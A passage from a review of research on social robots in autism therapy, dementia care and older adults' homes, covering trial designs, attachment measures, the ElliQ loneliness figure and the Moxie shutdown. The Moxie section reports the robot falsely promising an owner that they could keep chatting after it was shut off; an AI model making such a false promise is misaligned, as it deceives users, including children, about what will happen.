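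Without the robot present, a researcher tested the children's joint attention, which means noticing and sharing what another person is attending to. The nine children with usable scores averaged 16.9 a month before the robot arrived, 15.7 on its first day, 20.9 on its last day and 18.2 a month later. The gain during the robot's stay was statistically significant. A month after it left, about half the gain remained, and the difference from the first day was no longer significant.

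These results are encouraging because the children used the skill with a person. But the study had no control group, and the children took the same kind of test four times, so practice may explain some of the gain. Caregivers also reported more eye contact and communication, but they knew their child was having therapy and probably hoped it would work.

Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism*, gave a robot more freedom to learn what suited each child. Their robot, Kiwi, posed as a space explorer who needed a child's help to get home. The 17 children were aged 3 to 7 and played number games with it for about six weeks on average. Kiwi chose one of five difficulty levels for each game and learned from a simple score:

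- If the child made no more than five mistakes, the score was the level, so a game at level 4 earned 4 points.
- If the child made more than five, the score was the same number with a minus sign, so the game earned −4.

Over many games, a robot that seeks high scores should settle on the hardest level the child can usually manage. Kiwi similarly learned how much help to give after a mistake. For the mildest hint, Kiwi repeated how many crystals the child needed in the box, and for the strongest, it told the child exactly how many more to add.

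Kiwi's choice of difficulty level began to settle only after more than 100 games, or around ten sessions. The children averaged only 14 sessions, so the robot spent much of its stay learning what they could do. Among the seven children with usable recordings, those who needed the easiest games were the least engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children faced too many hard games while the robot was still learning, in which case slow personalisation mainly hurt the children who most needed it.

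The children's scores on each of two parts of a standard mathematics test rose by about 7 points, but they were also in full-time education, and no comparison group took the test twice without the robot. One child gained 15 and 12 points even though Kiwi never found suitable levels for them, which shows that a child could improve when the personalisation failed. Clabaugh and colleagues attribute the gains to the child's low starting scores. Matarić, who led the project, had co-founded Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, and Clabaugh later worked there.

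### Robots compared with therapists

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials from DREAM, a European project that compared a robot with a human therapist. Both trials targeted joint attention, imitation and turn-taking. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years had 12 sessions in a clinic. In the second, 63 slightly older children had five sessions with a simpler set-up for schools or homes. In both trials, the robot groups did about as well as the standard-treatment groups. In the clinic trial, the robot also significantly increased engagement.

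*The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes how the clinic sessions worked, although it reports 61 children and eight sessions. The robot, a NAO, might wave and ask the child to do the same. It then praised the child or asked them to try again, and after three failed attempts a therapist stepped in. A second therapist sat behind the child, checked how the robot had interpreted the child's behaviour and corrected its response if necessary. The children in the other group did the same exercises with a person.

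The robot therefore did not free a therapist for other work. A clinic might still want a robot if it keeps a bored four-year-old interested, but these sessions do not support buying robots to make up for a shortage of therapists. Billing and colleagues also describe no untreated group, so equal results could mean either that both treatments worked or that the children in both groups improved as they got older.

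A Dutch trial came closer to isolating what a robot adds. Van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, studied a therapy that uses a child's own motivation to teach communication. According to the summary in Physician's Weekly, 25 children had the therapy, 25 had it with a robot and 23 had their usual treatment. The groups' general social and communication skills did not differ significantly when treatment ended. Differences emerged only three months later, and *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* reports that the robot group had improved most. A benefit could appear after the robot has gone if children need time to practise, but this is surprising enough that researchers should repeat the trial.

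The wider evidence is inconclusive. In Kim and Jeon's review, the pooled effect on social and communication skills was 0.45, with a range from −0.52 to 1.42. In *Robots for Autism Therapy*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati review 304 studies from 2001 to 2024 and describe a shift from short laboratory sessions to robots that work more independently for days or weeks. The newer studies are more realistic, but they still need control groups.

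### What the robots adapted

The table sets out what each robot changed for the individual and what the researchers compared it with.

| Robot | What varied between users | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Paro in care homes | Nothing | Switched-off seal and usual care |
| Tabletop robot at home | Difficulty | The same children before and after |
| Kiwi at home | Difficulty and amount of help | The same children before and after |
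| NAO in the DREAM clinic | Difficulty | A person using the same difficulty levels |

None of these studies compared an adapting robot with the same robot on fixed settings. Even in DREAM, children in both groups moved to a harder level once they had mastered the previous one, so personalisation cannot explain any difference between the groups. Clabaugh and colleagues mention mixed results from earlier work. Leyzberg and colleagues helped people solve puzzles faster by using a model of what they knew. But in a study by Castellano and colleagues, a robot that had learned from 15 minutes of interaction adapted no better than one that chose its empathetic responses at random.

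None of the four robots adapted to users' values either, although Kiwi's scoring rule contained a value judgement. The rule favoured harder games and penalised help. Many parents and teachers would agree with that, but a child who had struggled all day at school might have wanted a rest, with easy games and plenty of hints. Kiwi had no way to learn this preference, although it could learn how well the child counted.

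In the studies of language-model robots that Qiu and colleagues reviewed, people generally liked robots that responded to what they said. People with dementia and care professionals also asked for a kind tone and expressions they could customise. But many of the studies did not compare the robot with a scripted one, a human or ordinary care. Some researchers tested healthy adults instead of the intended users, and few reported how often the robot failed or a person had to step in. Browne and colleagues were an exception, reporting that their robot gave a stock response to 47% of the inputs it classified because its confidence in its interpretation was too low.

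Qiu and colleagues describe a study by Bossema and colleagues in which older adults drew pictures with a robot. The participants preferred to act as curators, judging the robot's suggestions and approving the ones they liked, rather than hand over the decisions. Drawing is a low-stakes task that people do for pleasure, so the same people might be glad to let the robot decide when to give a reminder. Still, a robot could suggest changes to a user's value profile and let the user approve them. It might say to Ruth, the care-home resident, "You've asked me twice not to tell Helen about visitors. Shall I always leave them out?"

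A tired person may say yes to everything, so Ruth also needs a way to undo a change. In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) recommend making personalisation reversible, with clear controls to review, pause or reset it.

### The people around the robot

Participants in a robot trial usually get human support as well as a robot. The children in Scassellati and colleagues' study each spent almost 11 hours over the month in structured play with a caregiver. This play could improve a child's social skills even if the robot did little. The families could also call a helpline at any hour, and the researchers gave siblings robotic toys so that they would not interrupt. A family that bought the same robot in a shop might get much less from it.

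Moyle and colleagues deliberately kept this help to a minimum by leaving residents alone with Paro. The small effects they found may therefore be closer to what Paro does by itself, although someone still had to bring and collect it 30 times for each resident. Kim and Jeon recommend robots only as an addition to human care, with a person guiding the sessions, so trials should report that person's hours as part of the treatment. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also propose measuring staff workload, false alarms per day and the time it takes to recover from faults.

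Residents and staff can see whether a seal moves, so they can tell who has the robot. Fan and colleagues judged that only one of the trials they reviewed had a low risk of bias from this. Moyle and colleagues had each person who coded the videos work on only one group. This kept coders from favouring Paro over the toy, but a lenient coder could have shifted a whole group's scores. The coders agreed very closely, which makes that less likely.

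Novelty inflates early results. In the Paro trial, the effect on pleasure compared with usual care was 0.78 in the first week, 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Residents looked less at both the working seal and the toy as the weeks passed, but the seal's advantage in holding their gaze did not shrink. Five weeks after the sessions stopped, there was little sign of benefit. A lack of lasting benefit matters more in autism therapy, where a child is supposed to keep the skill, than for a robot that comforts people while they hold it.

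Small samples are a problem even in the larger studies. Residents of the same care home tend to get similar ratings from its staff, so 15 residents of one home provide less information than 15 from different homes. Given the similarity that Moyle and colleagues measured for staff-rated agitation, their 415 residents provided only as much information as about 215 residents who each lived in a different home, even before allowing for the missing forms.

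Averages also hide people who dislike the robot. Residents with Paro showed more anger than those in usual care in the first and fifth weeks. The videos suggested that a few people were angry because the seal interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it or somebody took it away. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a review of randomised trials, notes another study in which robots had some negative effects on irritability. People who hate the idea of a robot can also refuse to join a trial, so its results may not apply to them.

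Staff could prevent some of this anger by asking what a resident is doing before they put a robotic seal in her lap. They could also choose more carefully who gets one. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes an analysis of Paro in which residents with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more. The researchers advised using the seal only for people with low to moderate agitation. This excludes highly agitated people from a treatment meant to calm, but it suggests that fitting the treatment to the person can start with deciding whether to offer a robot.

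### A trial of value adaptation

To isolate the effect of value adaptation, researchers would give every participant the same robot, with the same voice, memory and safeguards. They could recruit care-home residents who can still explain what matters to them, and use interviews to make a value profile for each resident. They would then randomly assign each resident's robot to use either that profile or the manufacturer's default priorities. Because both groups would be interviewed, the extra attention could not explain a difference between them.

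In this trial, unlike one of a moving robot seal, researchers could keep participants from knowing which version they had. They could also hide this from the person who later asks for participants' opinions. Hiding it conflicts with the principle that a robot should tell its user how its priorities have changed. Researchers could reduce the conflict by getting residents' agreement beforehand, limiting the trial to low-stakes decisions and explaining everything at the end.

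The two groups would differ only when a resident's profile and the default led to different actions. If a robot faced 30 value tensions a month and both sets of priorities led to the same action in 24, only the other six could show an effect. The researchers should therefore choose in advance decisions on which the profile and the default are likely to differ, such as whether the robot waits for permission to enter, how often it repeats a reminder and whether it tells a relative about visitors.

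Mood would be a poor main outcome. If Ruth's robot stops telling Helen about visitors, it has respected Ruth's wishes even if she is no more cheerful. Instead, an interviewer could tell each resident about some of the robot's decisions that day and ask whether it did the right thing. The trial should also count missed medicines, falls, family visits and staff hours, in case the robot pleases residents while their care gets worse.

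Such a trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 63 for an effect of 0.5. Each resident could instead spend two months with each version, in random order. If residents' scores in the two periods had a correlation of 0.6, about 160 people in total would be enough to detect the smaller effect. But this design works badly if a resident's dementia worsens quickly between the periods, or if she stops confiding in the robot because it shared too much in the first period.

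## Field studies of people living with robots

In the Paro trial, a research assistant brought the robot seal and took it away 15 minutes later. Someone who lives with a robot, by contrast, gets used to it, may come to rely on it and may one day lose it. Researchers have followed parts of this process in retirement villages and private homes. Most of these studies are small and few have a comparison group, but some cover several years.

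### Pepper in two retirement villages

Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, studied whether the emotional deception and attachment that worry ethicists occur in practice. They took a Pepper robot to two retirement villages, where residents live independently in their own flats. Each participant had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks, in which Pepper talked about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds.

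Seventeen people took part. The researchers excluded two who scored below 15 out of 30 on a test of memory and reasoning, and a third could not finish the study. The remaining 14 were aged 61 to 90. Ten had four sessions with an emotive Pepper and four with a neutral one, in varying order. The other four met only the neutral version. The emotive version spoke faster and at a higher pitch, raised its chin and made larger arm movements to seem happy, and did the opposite to seem sad. An experimenter out of sight told Pepper when to continue. If a participant described a happy trip to Greece, Pepper replied that it sounded nice and went on with the lecture.

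Participants rated nine statements about their attachment to Pepper on a five-point scale after the fourth session, after the eighth and at a final meeting without the robot. Five people had low attachment, seven medium and two high. Average attachment did not differ significantly over time or with the emotive behaviour. The two highly attached people averaged 4.06 out of 5, and their scores were high from the fourth session to the final meeting.

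Both of them were among the ten participants, out of 14, who had met the emotive robot. Even if the robot's behaviour had no effect on attachment, there would be about a 49% chance that both came from that group (10/14 × 9/13 = 0.49).

People who had met the emotive robot did see it as more of a social being, and agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". However, the researchers made 22 comparisons, covering 13 aspects of acceptance and perception and the nine attachment statements, and about one would look significant by chance alone. These differences may be early signs of emotional deception, or they may be due to chance.

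### Why the worry about dementia remains

A comparison of ten people with four can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more, over twice what researchers usually call large, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of the emotive behaviour. The two highly attached people made up 14% of the sample, but with so few participants, the share in the wider population could plausibly be between 2% and 43%.

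A larger sample of similar people would still leave the main question open. Thirteen participants were married or in a relationship and said they did not feel lonely, so they had less reason to look to Pepper for company. Most also said they thought of it as a machine or a tool. A person with dementia may forget this, and the analysis did not include the two people with low test scores. Van Maris and colleagues mention an earlier study by Klamer and Allouch in which people with mild cognitive impairment scored higher on nearly all of a similar set of measures, though that study used a different robot and different activities.

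Pepper also gave people little to become attached to. Its visits were scheduled and scripted, and it showed only mild emotion, as the researchers intended. The low scores are reassuring about a robot that gives short talks to healthy people with partners, but they are a poor guide to what might happen to Ruth, who has early dementia and whose robot sits on her table all day and remembers what she tells it.

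Highly attached participants gave Pepper an average of 3.75 out of 5 for trust, compared with 2.75 among those with low attachment. This doesn't show whether attachment led to trust or the reverse. Either way, the people most attached to a robot may also be the least likely to question what it tells them, which is a pattern to look for in frailer users.

### Why measures of attachment disagree

In interviews at the end of the study, four people said they would miss Pepper, and two of them had scored low on the attachment questionnaire. Van Maris and colleagues suggest that they would miss the social occasion and the novelty more than the robot. They may also have grown fond of the experimenter, who visited twice a week for a month.

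The interviews are also relevant to Sparrow's claim that people can love a robot only if they believe, at some level, that it loves them. After the researchers explained the term, three participants called Pepper emotionally deceptive, including the two highly attached participants. All three found the deception acceptable because a robot without it would have seemed too much like a machine. So the most attached people could recognise the pretence, at least when asked.

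No established questionnaire for attachment to robots existed, so van Maris and colleagues adapted one about attachment to consumer products. Researchers often adapted measures from other fields in this way. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, discuss Mitchell and Jeon's review of 30 studies, all of which relied on self-reports. The instruments included an inventory of romantic love and a scale for rapport with customer-service staff. Sixteen of the studies lasted less than a day, and only five lasted two months or more.

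Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of attachment. Suppose Ruth uses her robot every day, tells an interviewer that it is only a gadget, and cries when it goes away for repair. She might use it daily only because she needs reminders to take her tablets. She might mean what she tells the interviewer, or she might be embarrassed to admit that she is fond of a machine. Her tears are better evidence of attachment, but she might also be afraid of missing her tablets. Each measure captures something different, so researchers need to use several and record what the robot was doing for the user at the time.

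### Four questions about a bond

Khan and Blagrove propose a stricter procedure, based on research with infants, couples and animals. It asks four questions about one person and one robot:

1. **Is there a lasting tie?** The person seeks the robot out voluntarily after the novelty has worn off, says that it matters to them, and is distressed when it really goes away.
2. **Is the tie to this robot?** The person prefers it to a matched alternative, ideally an identical machine with which they have no history.
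3. **Does the robot regulate the person's body or feelings?** For example, their heart rate or stress hormones rise less under pressure when it is there.
4. **Does it provide security?** The person turns to it when frightened or unwell, or explores more confidently when it is available.

The answers lead to one of six classifications.

| Classification | What a study has to establish |
|---|---|
| Attachment | A lasting tie to this robot, which provides security |
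| Affective social bond | A lasting tie to this robot, which regulates the person's state |
| Affiliative preference | A lasting tie to this robot |
| Affectional tie | A lasting tie, but not a preference for this robot |
| Non-specific regulation | An effect on the person's state that any similar robot might have |
| No relationship to classify | No lasting tie |

These are different kinds of relationship, not degrees of the same one. A person might find a robot calming without caring which one it is, or treasure a particular robot that doesn't calm them. A single questionnaire score hides this difference.

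The verdict for the Pepper study would probably be "no relationship to classify". Its sessions were scheduled, so nobody could show that participants sought the robot out, and the researchers did not record distress at a real separation. That verdict would mean that the study could not establish what kind of tie the two highly attached people had to the robot, not that they felt nothing.

Khan and Blagrove found no published case in which researchers had shown both that a person preferred a particular robot and that the robot affected the person's body. By their standard, nobody has yet demonstrated an affective social bond with a robot. They also use "attachment" much more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. A woman who would grieve for her robot is emotionally attached to it in the sense that matters for her care, even if she never turns to it when she is frightened.

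The second question is awkward for robots that adapt. Khan and Blagrove suggest offering people a choice between their own robot and an identical one, after wiping the stored history from the first or copying it to the second. They expect a truly selective person to prefer the original machine even after its history has moved. But Ruth might reasonably feel that her robot is whichever one stores the information about her daughter and her late husband. Khan and Blagrove also suggest that moving a user's history to a new system could soften a loss, which would make little sense if people cared only about the original hardware.

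### ElliQ and the 95% figure

ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot, now has thousands of users. The best-known claim about it is that it cuts loneliness by 95%. ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) attributes the figure to a pilot that the New York State Office for the Aging and the robot's maker, Intuition Robotics, ran with more than 800 people. *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) repeats the figure and adds that government programmes are giving the robot away.

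The 95% claim may well come from a survey described on the maker's ElliQ blog. The company sent questions to 278 people who had used the robot for at least 30 days, and it counted 95.9% of the 173 who answered as less lonely. This result is the share of people whose loneliness fell, whereas the claim's wording suggests that people became 95% less lonely. Someone who felt slightly less lonely might therefore count as much as someone who felt far less lonely.

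*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports that 80% of 173 users agreed that they felt less lonely. These appear to be the same people behind the company's figure, so the two percentages probably count different answers as agreement. If none of the 105 people who did not reply felt less lonely, the share falls to about 60% using the company's figure and 50% using the 80% figure. The survey also excluded anyone who gave up on the robot in the first month.

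The larger problem is that the survey had no comparison group, so some users might have become less lonely without the robot. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), the academic account of the robot, has eight authors, three of whom work for Intuition Robotics. Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, told The Robot Report that the next step would be a randomised trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else".

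*Effects of a proactive social robot for older adults in reducing loneliness*, a registration listed by Veeva, describes a planned randomised trial with people who live alone, in which one group would wait for its robots. That design would control for changes over time but not for the pleasure of getting a new device, so Broadbent's "something else" is the better comparison.

The survey is still useful evidence that many people who keep ElliQ like having it. Others were surprised or annoyed when it spoke first, and participants in other studies found proactive behaviour intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence. One person may welcome a remark at breakfast that another finds disruptive, so it makes sense to adapt how often a robot starts a conversation to each user.

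ElliQ learns from its users to personalise its suggestions, but its software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot see how. The company also updates it every three or four weeks. Someone who has had ElliQ for a year has therefore used a dozen or more slightly different versions of the robot, and a change in their feelings about it might come from the updates.

### Months and years with a robot at home

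*The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of people using robots in real homes. The robots stayed for between two days and four years. In 32 of the studies, people could use the robot as they pleased. Only five were randomised trials.

The four-year case involved Hyodol, the Korean doll. In interviews, every participant said they felt less lonely or less bored because the doll made them talk. Eight seemed to have lost all contact with their families, and the pandemic had worsened their isolation. One said they would be depressed without the doll. These accounts make it plausible that Hyodol helps very isolated people, and they suggest how much such a person could lose if it broke. But interviews with people who have kept a doll for years are likely to miss those who stopped using it after a month.

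Stronger evidence about Hyodol is scarce. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found one randomised trial, but the researchers did not report how they assigned people to groups, and it was unclear whether those who measured the results knew who had a doll. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes another study, in which researchers sorted Hyodol users into three groups by how they engaged with the doll. Loneliness and depression fell in some groups, but the decreases were not statistically significant.

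The same review includes a more encouraging two-month study of a different care robot. Sixty older people living alone took part, half with the robot and half in a control group. Isolation, loneliness and depression changed significantly more favourably in the robot group. Participants credited the feeling of having someone there, the return of a daily routine and greater confidence in managing for themselves. Some of the novelty can fade in two months, but a study of that length can't show what happens over years.

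In the home studies, people generally enjoyed a robot's features at first and used it less once they knew what it could do. Surprising or accidental behaviour revived their interest in some cases, and users in three studies wanted more varied behaviour or a robot that learned. Varied conversation might hold people's interest for longer, but they also needed robots to be fairly predictable.

The setting affects what researchers can notice. In a care home, a nurse may see that a resident has stopped talking to her robot or panics when it is charging. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that a private home has no staff on site and often long gaps between visits. If researchers rely mainly on the robot's record of use, they may mistake someone who leaves it on all day but ignores it for an engaged user.

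### Robots with language models

A language model gives a robot much more to say, which might slow the loss of interest or strengthen the bond. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use such models. It concludes that most of the evidence consists of "snapshot" observations, which cannot show how trust and roles change as a robot becomes part of a household, but it gives no percentage. Its search ended in July 2025, so the robots it covers ran on models that are now well behind the best.

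The main exception in their review is a three-year study by Hsu and colleagues of a robot for people living with dementia. A human operator controlled the robot at first, and a GPT model later took over. Wang and colleagues cite this work when they warn that personalisation can make vulnerable users emotionally dependent, and that suddenly taking the robot away can do significant harm. This is one of the few warnings based on long experience with the people concerned, but it does not show how common such harm is, or whether a robot without personalisation would have caused less.

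*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) combined focus groups in Britain and Japan with a trial of a robot in homes. The participants included 17 older people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. They liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, awkward turn-taking, shallow conversation, privacy and the robot taking the place of people. Newer models may fix the slowness and shallowness, but the concerns about privacy and replacing people would probably grow as the robot became better company.

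The study examined whether people found the robot acceptable, but not whether it made them less lonely. No one has yet published evidence on a freely conversing robot that is comparable to a year-long controlled trial in the homes of people with dementia.

### When a robot leaves or outlives its purpose

Families can keep a robot long after anyone expects it to be useful. Khan and Blagrove describe a follow-up by Zhao and McEwen, four years after a 180-day trial of a robot in family homes. Of 19 families, 18 still had the same robot. The researchers interviewed them and recorded each robot's location and condition.

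Keeping a robot for so long suggests that it mattered to the family, but families also keep things because nobody has thrown them out. Khan and Blagrove classify these families' ties to their robots as affectional, even though their first question requires distress at a real separation. The families had not been separated from their robots, so nobody knows how they would have reacted.

When Sony withdrew support for its robot dog, AIBO, in 2014, some owners paid independent repairers to keep their own dogs running instead of moving to newer models. Khan and Blagrove treat this as the clearest evidence so far that people can prefer a particular robot to a working replacement. The owners who paid for repairs were presumably the most devoted, so they were not a random sample. Still, their choice means a manufacturer cannot assume that a new unit will make up for the loss of an old one.

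In a study by Nozawa and colleagues, children had a robot at home for seven days and then went through a planned separation. They touched the robot more during it, as a child might reach for a favourite blanket. But the researchers did not offer a second, identical robot, so the children may have wanted something to hold rather than that robot in particular.

A software update can also make users feel they have lost a robot that is still in their home. People who use companion apps have reported grief after an update changed a character's personality, as if someone they knew had gone. Apps have no body, so the comparison is imperfect, but a robot that adapts to its user carries the same risk. If an update wiped Ruth's value profile, she would lose a familiar companion and the agreements about how it should behave. The robot might start telling her daughter Helen about visitors again and forget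 how Ruth likes to be woken.

Khan and Blagrove offer a biological explanation of why such losses could hurt more than users expect. Animals that live together can come to rely on each other to keep their stress, sleep and body temperature steady, and their bodies have to readjust when one of them is gone. If a robot took on part of that role, its user might not notice until the robot was gone. This is a hypothesis about robots, drawn mostly from research on animals and on human relationships. It gives researchers a reason to measure sleep and stress before a robot arrives and after it is removed, because a mood questionnaire might not detect the change.

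They argue strongly against deliberately separating children, care-home residents or dependent older people from robots for research, and would study only interruptions that happen anyway. This conflicts with Draper and Sorell's proposal to remove the robot temporarily as part of a trial period. Timing can partly reconcile the two positions, because a break after the first week, when the user can ask for the robot back at any moment, carries much less risk than one after a year.

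Researchers often treat collecting the robot at the end of a study as an administrative task. Van Maris and colleagues took more care, giving each participant a photograph of themselves with Pepper and the experimenter's contact details in case they wanted to see the robot again. A person with dementia might not remember what the photograph was for or be able to arrange a visit, so staff would have to notice and respond to any distress. People may also hide their grief because they expect others to find it silly. Asking "Has it been quiet without the robot?" is more likely to get an honest answer than asking whether someone is upset about a machine.

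### Whether values shift over months

Several of these studies show that people's views of a robot change. In the retirement villages, participants found Pepper easier to use over time and felt less emotionally affected by it. In homes, people lost interest in features they had enjoyed. These changes in skill, feeling and preference don't show that anyone came to care more or less about privacy, independence or family.

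A robot that adapts to its user could easily confuse boredom with a change in values. If Ruth chats to her robot every evening in March but hardly at all in May, she may have started to value her privacy more, or she may have heard all its stories and lost interest. If the robot wrongly concluded that she wanted privacy, it might stop asking how she was just as she was becoming bored and lonely.

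Wang and colleagues list "value drift" and emotional dependence among the ethical concerns about long-term companions. None of the field studies described here measured value drift by asking the same people at intervals how they ranked their values. Van Maris and colleagues came closest to this schedule, with three rounds of questionnaires, but their questions were about the robot. The Hyodol users who had lived with a doll for years gave no ranking of their values from before it arrived, so it is unknown whether the doll changed what they wanted from other people.

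Researchers would not need new technology to measure whether living with a robot changes what people care about. Before the robot arrives, they could ask people to choose between concrete options, such as whether or not a daughter should hear about a bad night, and repeat the questions after one, three, six and twelve months. They would need to compare the answers with those of a similar group without robots, because illness, bereavement and moving house also change what people care about.

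These studies would also have to allow for people answering inconsistently. Suppose 30 out of 100 robot users put a different value first after six months. If 15 out of 100 people change their answer when asked again after only a week, half of those changes may be noise. If 24 out of 100 people without robots also change their answer over the six months, only about six of the 30 changes can be attributed to the robot. With 100 people in each group, that difference of six could be due to chance, and detecting it reliably would take about 800 people per group.

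Smaller studies could still find large shifts, or shifts in a particular direction. If most of the users who changed went from wanting family visits to being content with the robot, that would matter more than how many changed. Researchers would then have to offer those users more visits to check whether the change was an adaptive preference.

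## The Moxie shutdown and tests of AI toys

In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robot would soon stop working. Consumer groups have since tested cheaper talking toys and found that even working toys can fail children.

### A robot that depended on its maker

Moxie cost $799 and was for children aged 5 to 10, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. It gave them missions, such as drawing, doing breathing exercises or exploring ways to be kind to others. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* explains that these missions let children practise skills like turn-taking, eye contact and managing their emotions.

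The robot also adapted to the child. heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* describes how it recognised people, judged their mood and later brought up people and places they had mentioned. A language model on remote servers generated what it said, and Embodied paid for the computing. Parents owned the robot's body, but its conversation was a service that could end if the company failed. Hyodol's doll has a similar weakness because it relies on ChatGPT.

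Some parents had high hopes for Moxie or valued it highly. Fortune (2021) interviewed Ashley Nanayakkara, a teacher who joined the pilot programme hoping it would help her five-year-old son manage his emotions. A parent of autistic children wrote in AppleInsider that parents were losing a lifeline and a training tool. After the shutdown announcement, some parents proposed subscription fees far above anything Embodied had considered. These offers are stronger evidence that parents valued the robot than praise is, although some parents may mainly have wanted to spare their child the loss. The offers don't show that the children's social skills had improved.

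### What Embodied told families

Embodied said that an investor had failed to provide money at the last minute. It expected the service to end within days, but said that another company might take it over. Its message to customers also covered the practical consequences:

- It would give no refunds, except perhaps to people who had bought the robot in the last 30 days.
- Families paying in instalments still owed the rest.
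- It would delete the data it held about children unless somebody took over the service.
- It offered a letter to help parents explain the closure to a child.

Deleting the data protected the children's privacy, but it also erased the history that made each robot familiar. Embodied could have offered parents a copy first, though a new robot still might not have consoled every child. Marion Kern, a psychologist interviewed by heise online, thought replacing Moxie with another robot would not work for autistic children, because any break in their habits is very stressful.

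In one video that Popular Science describes, an owner named Heather asked Moxie whether to keep it on a shelf once it was off. The robot agreed and said they could then keep chatting. It later asked whether she wanted to share a favourite memory before they said goodbye. The question was kind, but the promise of more conversation was false, and a six-year-old might have believed it. A fixed rule about how the robot describes its shutdown could have prevented the false promise.

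The servers stayed on until 30 January 2025, according to *What Happens When Robots Die?* by Six Degrees of Robotics, so a child who said a tearful goodbye in December may have found the robot still talking weeks later. Embodied had released an update that let Moxie connect to OpenMoxie, software that runs on a family's own computer and keeps features such as the daily missions. But families had to install the update before the shutdown, then set up the software with help only from other users.

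### Who is responsible for a broken bond

In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 72 American adults who was to blame for the children's distress. They searched social media and found 11 videos directly about the shutdown, then made a four-minute film from four clips of upset children. Participants watched it, chose from a list whom they held responsible and explained what each should have done. They also said whether a company should have to keep a robot running once a child has bonded with it.

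Participants blamed the robot company most often, but not only the company. Yang and colleagues turned their answers into a shared-responsibility framework, which gives each party its own duties:

- **The company** should manage its money well and plan for what happens if it fails.
- **Developers** should make basic functions work without the company's servers.
- **Marketers** should not promise a friend who will always be there, and should warn parents about attachment.
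- **Parents** should limit time with the robot, explain that it is not alive and help the child cope with losing it.
- **Government** should regulate companies and perhaps step in when one fails.

When one party fails in its duties, others find theirs harder to meet. If a company advertises a robot to children as a friend for life, parents have to contradict the advertisement when they say that the robot is only a machine. Parents also can't fix a robot that its developers made entirely dependent on remote servers.

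The survey is weaker evidence that the public wants responsibility shared. The form listed six parties and asked separate questions about each one a participant chose, which made it easy to blame several. Participants had also just watched four minutes of clips of crying children, none of which covered OpenMoxie.

Yang and colleagues report that Democrats tended to blame corporate failures and Republicans to stress parents' responsibility. But only 14 participants identified as Democrats and 16 as Republicans, so the difference may not hold in a larger sample. Parents talked more about guiding a child through the loss, while people without children more often criticised the decision to buy the robot at all.

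Participants split almost evenly over whether the service should have to continue. Supporters suggested a final software update, a monthly fee or a government purchase of the company. Opponents asked who would pay for a bankrupt company's servers, and some thought that the dependence was unhealthy or that the loss was a useful lesson.

A legal duty to keep a robot running does little good if the company has run out of money. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest requiring companies to have a plan before the robot goes on sale, such as insurance or a reserve held by a third party. If running a robot cost $10 a month, the fee one participant proposed, a year's reserve would be $120, or about 15% of Moxie's price. That would give a family a year to prepare for the shutdown.

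They also propose a display that shows parents how often a child uses the robot and analyses the child's language for signs of attachment. This might reveal a problem early. It would also let parents monitor conversations that a nine-year-old thought were private, so the display should probably show hours of use and not what the child said.

### Helping a child let go

Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed Embodied's public messages and users' online reactions to the closure. They argue that companies often carefully design a user's first days with a social robot to build a bond, but give much less attention to the last days. Because Moxie had no structured ending, parents had to deal with the technical problems, explain what was happening and comfort their children. Jonas and colleagues recommend ways to retire social robots and propose a redesigned ending that would support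 healthy emotional detachment.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities, found that people who lost on-screen AI companions showed more closure when they had ended the relationship themselves. Those who thought the change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. Embodied's talk of a possible rescue may have had a similar effect on some families, although hiding a real possibility would have been dishonest.

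Letting a child control part of the ending, such as by choosing the last game, might therefore make the ending easier. But people who choose to leave a companion may already be less attached to it, so the choice itself may not bring closure. A robot could also spend its last weeks encouraging the child to play their usual games with a friend or a brother. Adapting to the child would help, because the robot would know which games those were.

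### Consumer tests of talking toys

Many newer toys put a language model in a plush animal or small robot. They are social robots too, though often much cheaper than Moxie. The best-known tests of these toys come from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Hughes (2026) reports the group's findings alongside New York's new ban in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*.

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys, but one would not stay online. The other three were Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy; Grok, a plush rocket from Curio; and Miko 3, a wheeled robot. The researchers talked to these three and asked them about unsuitable subjects.

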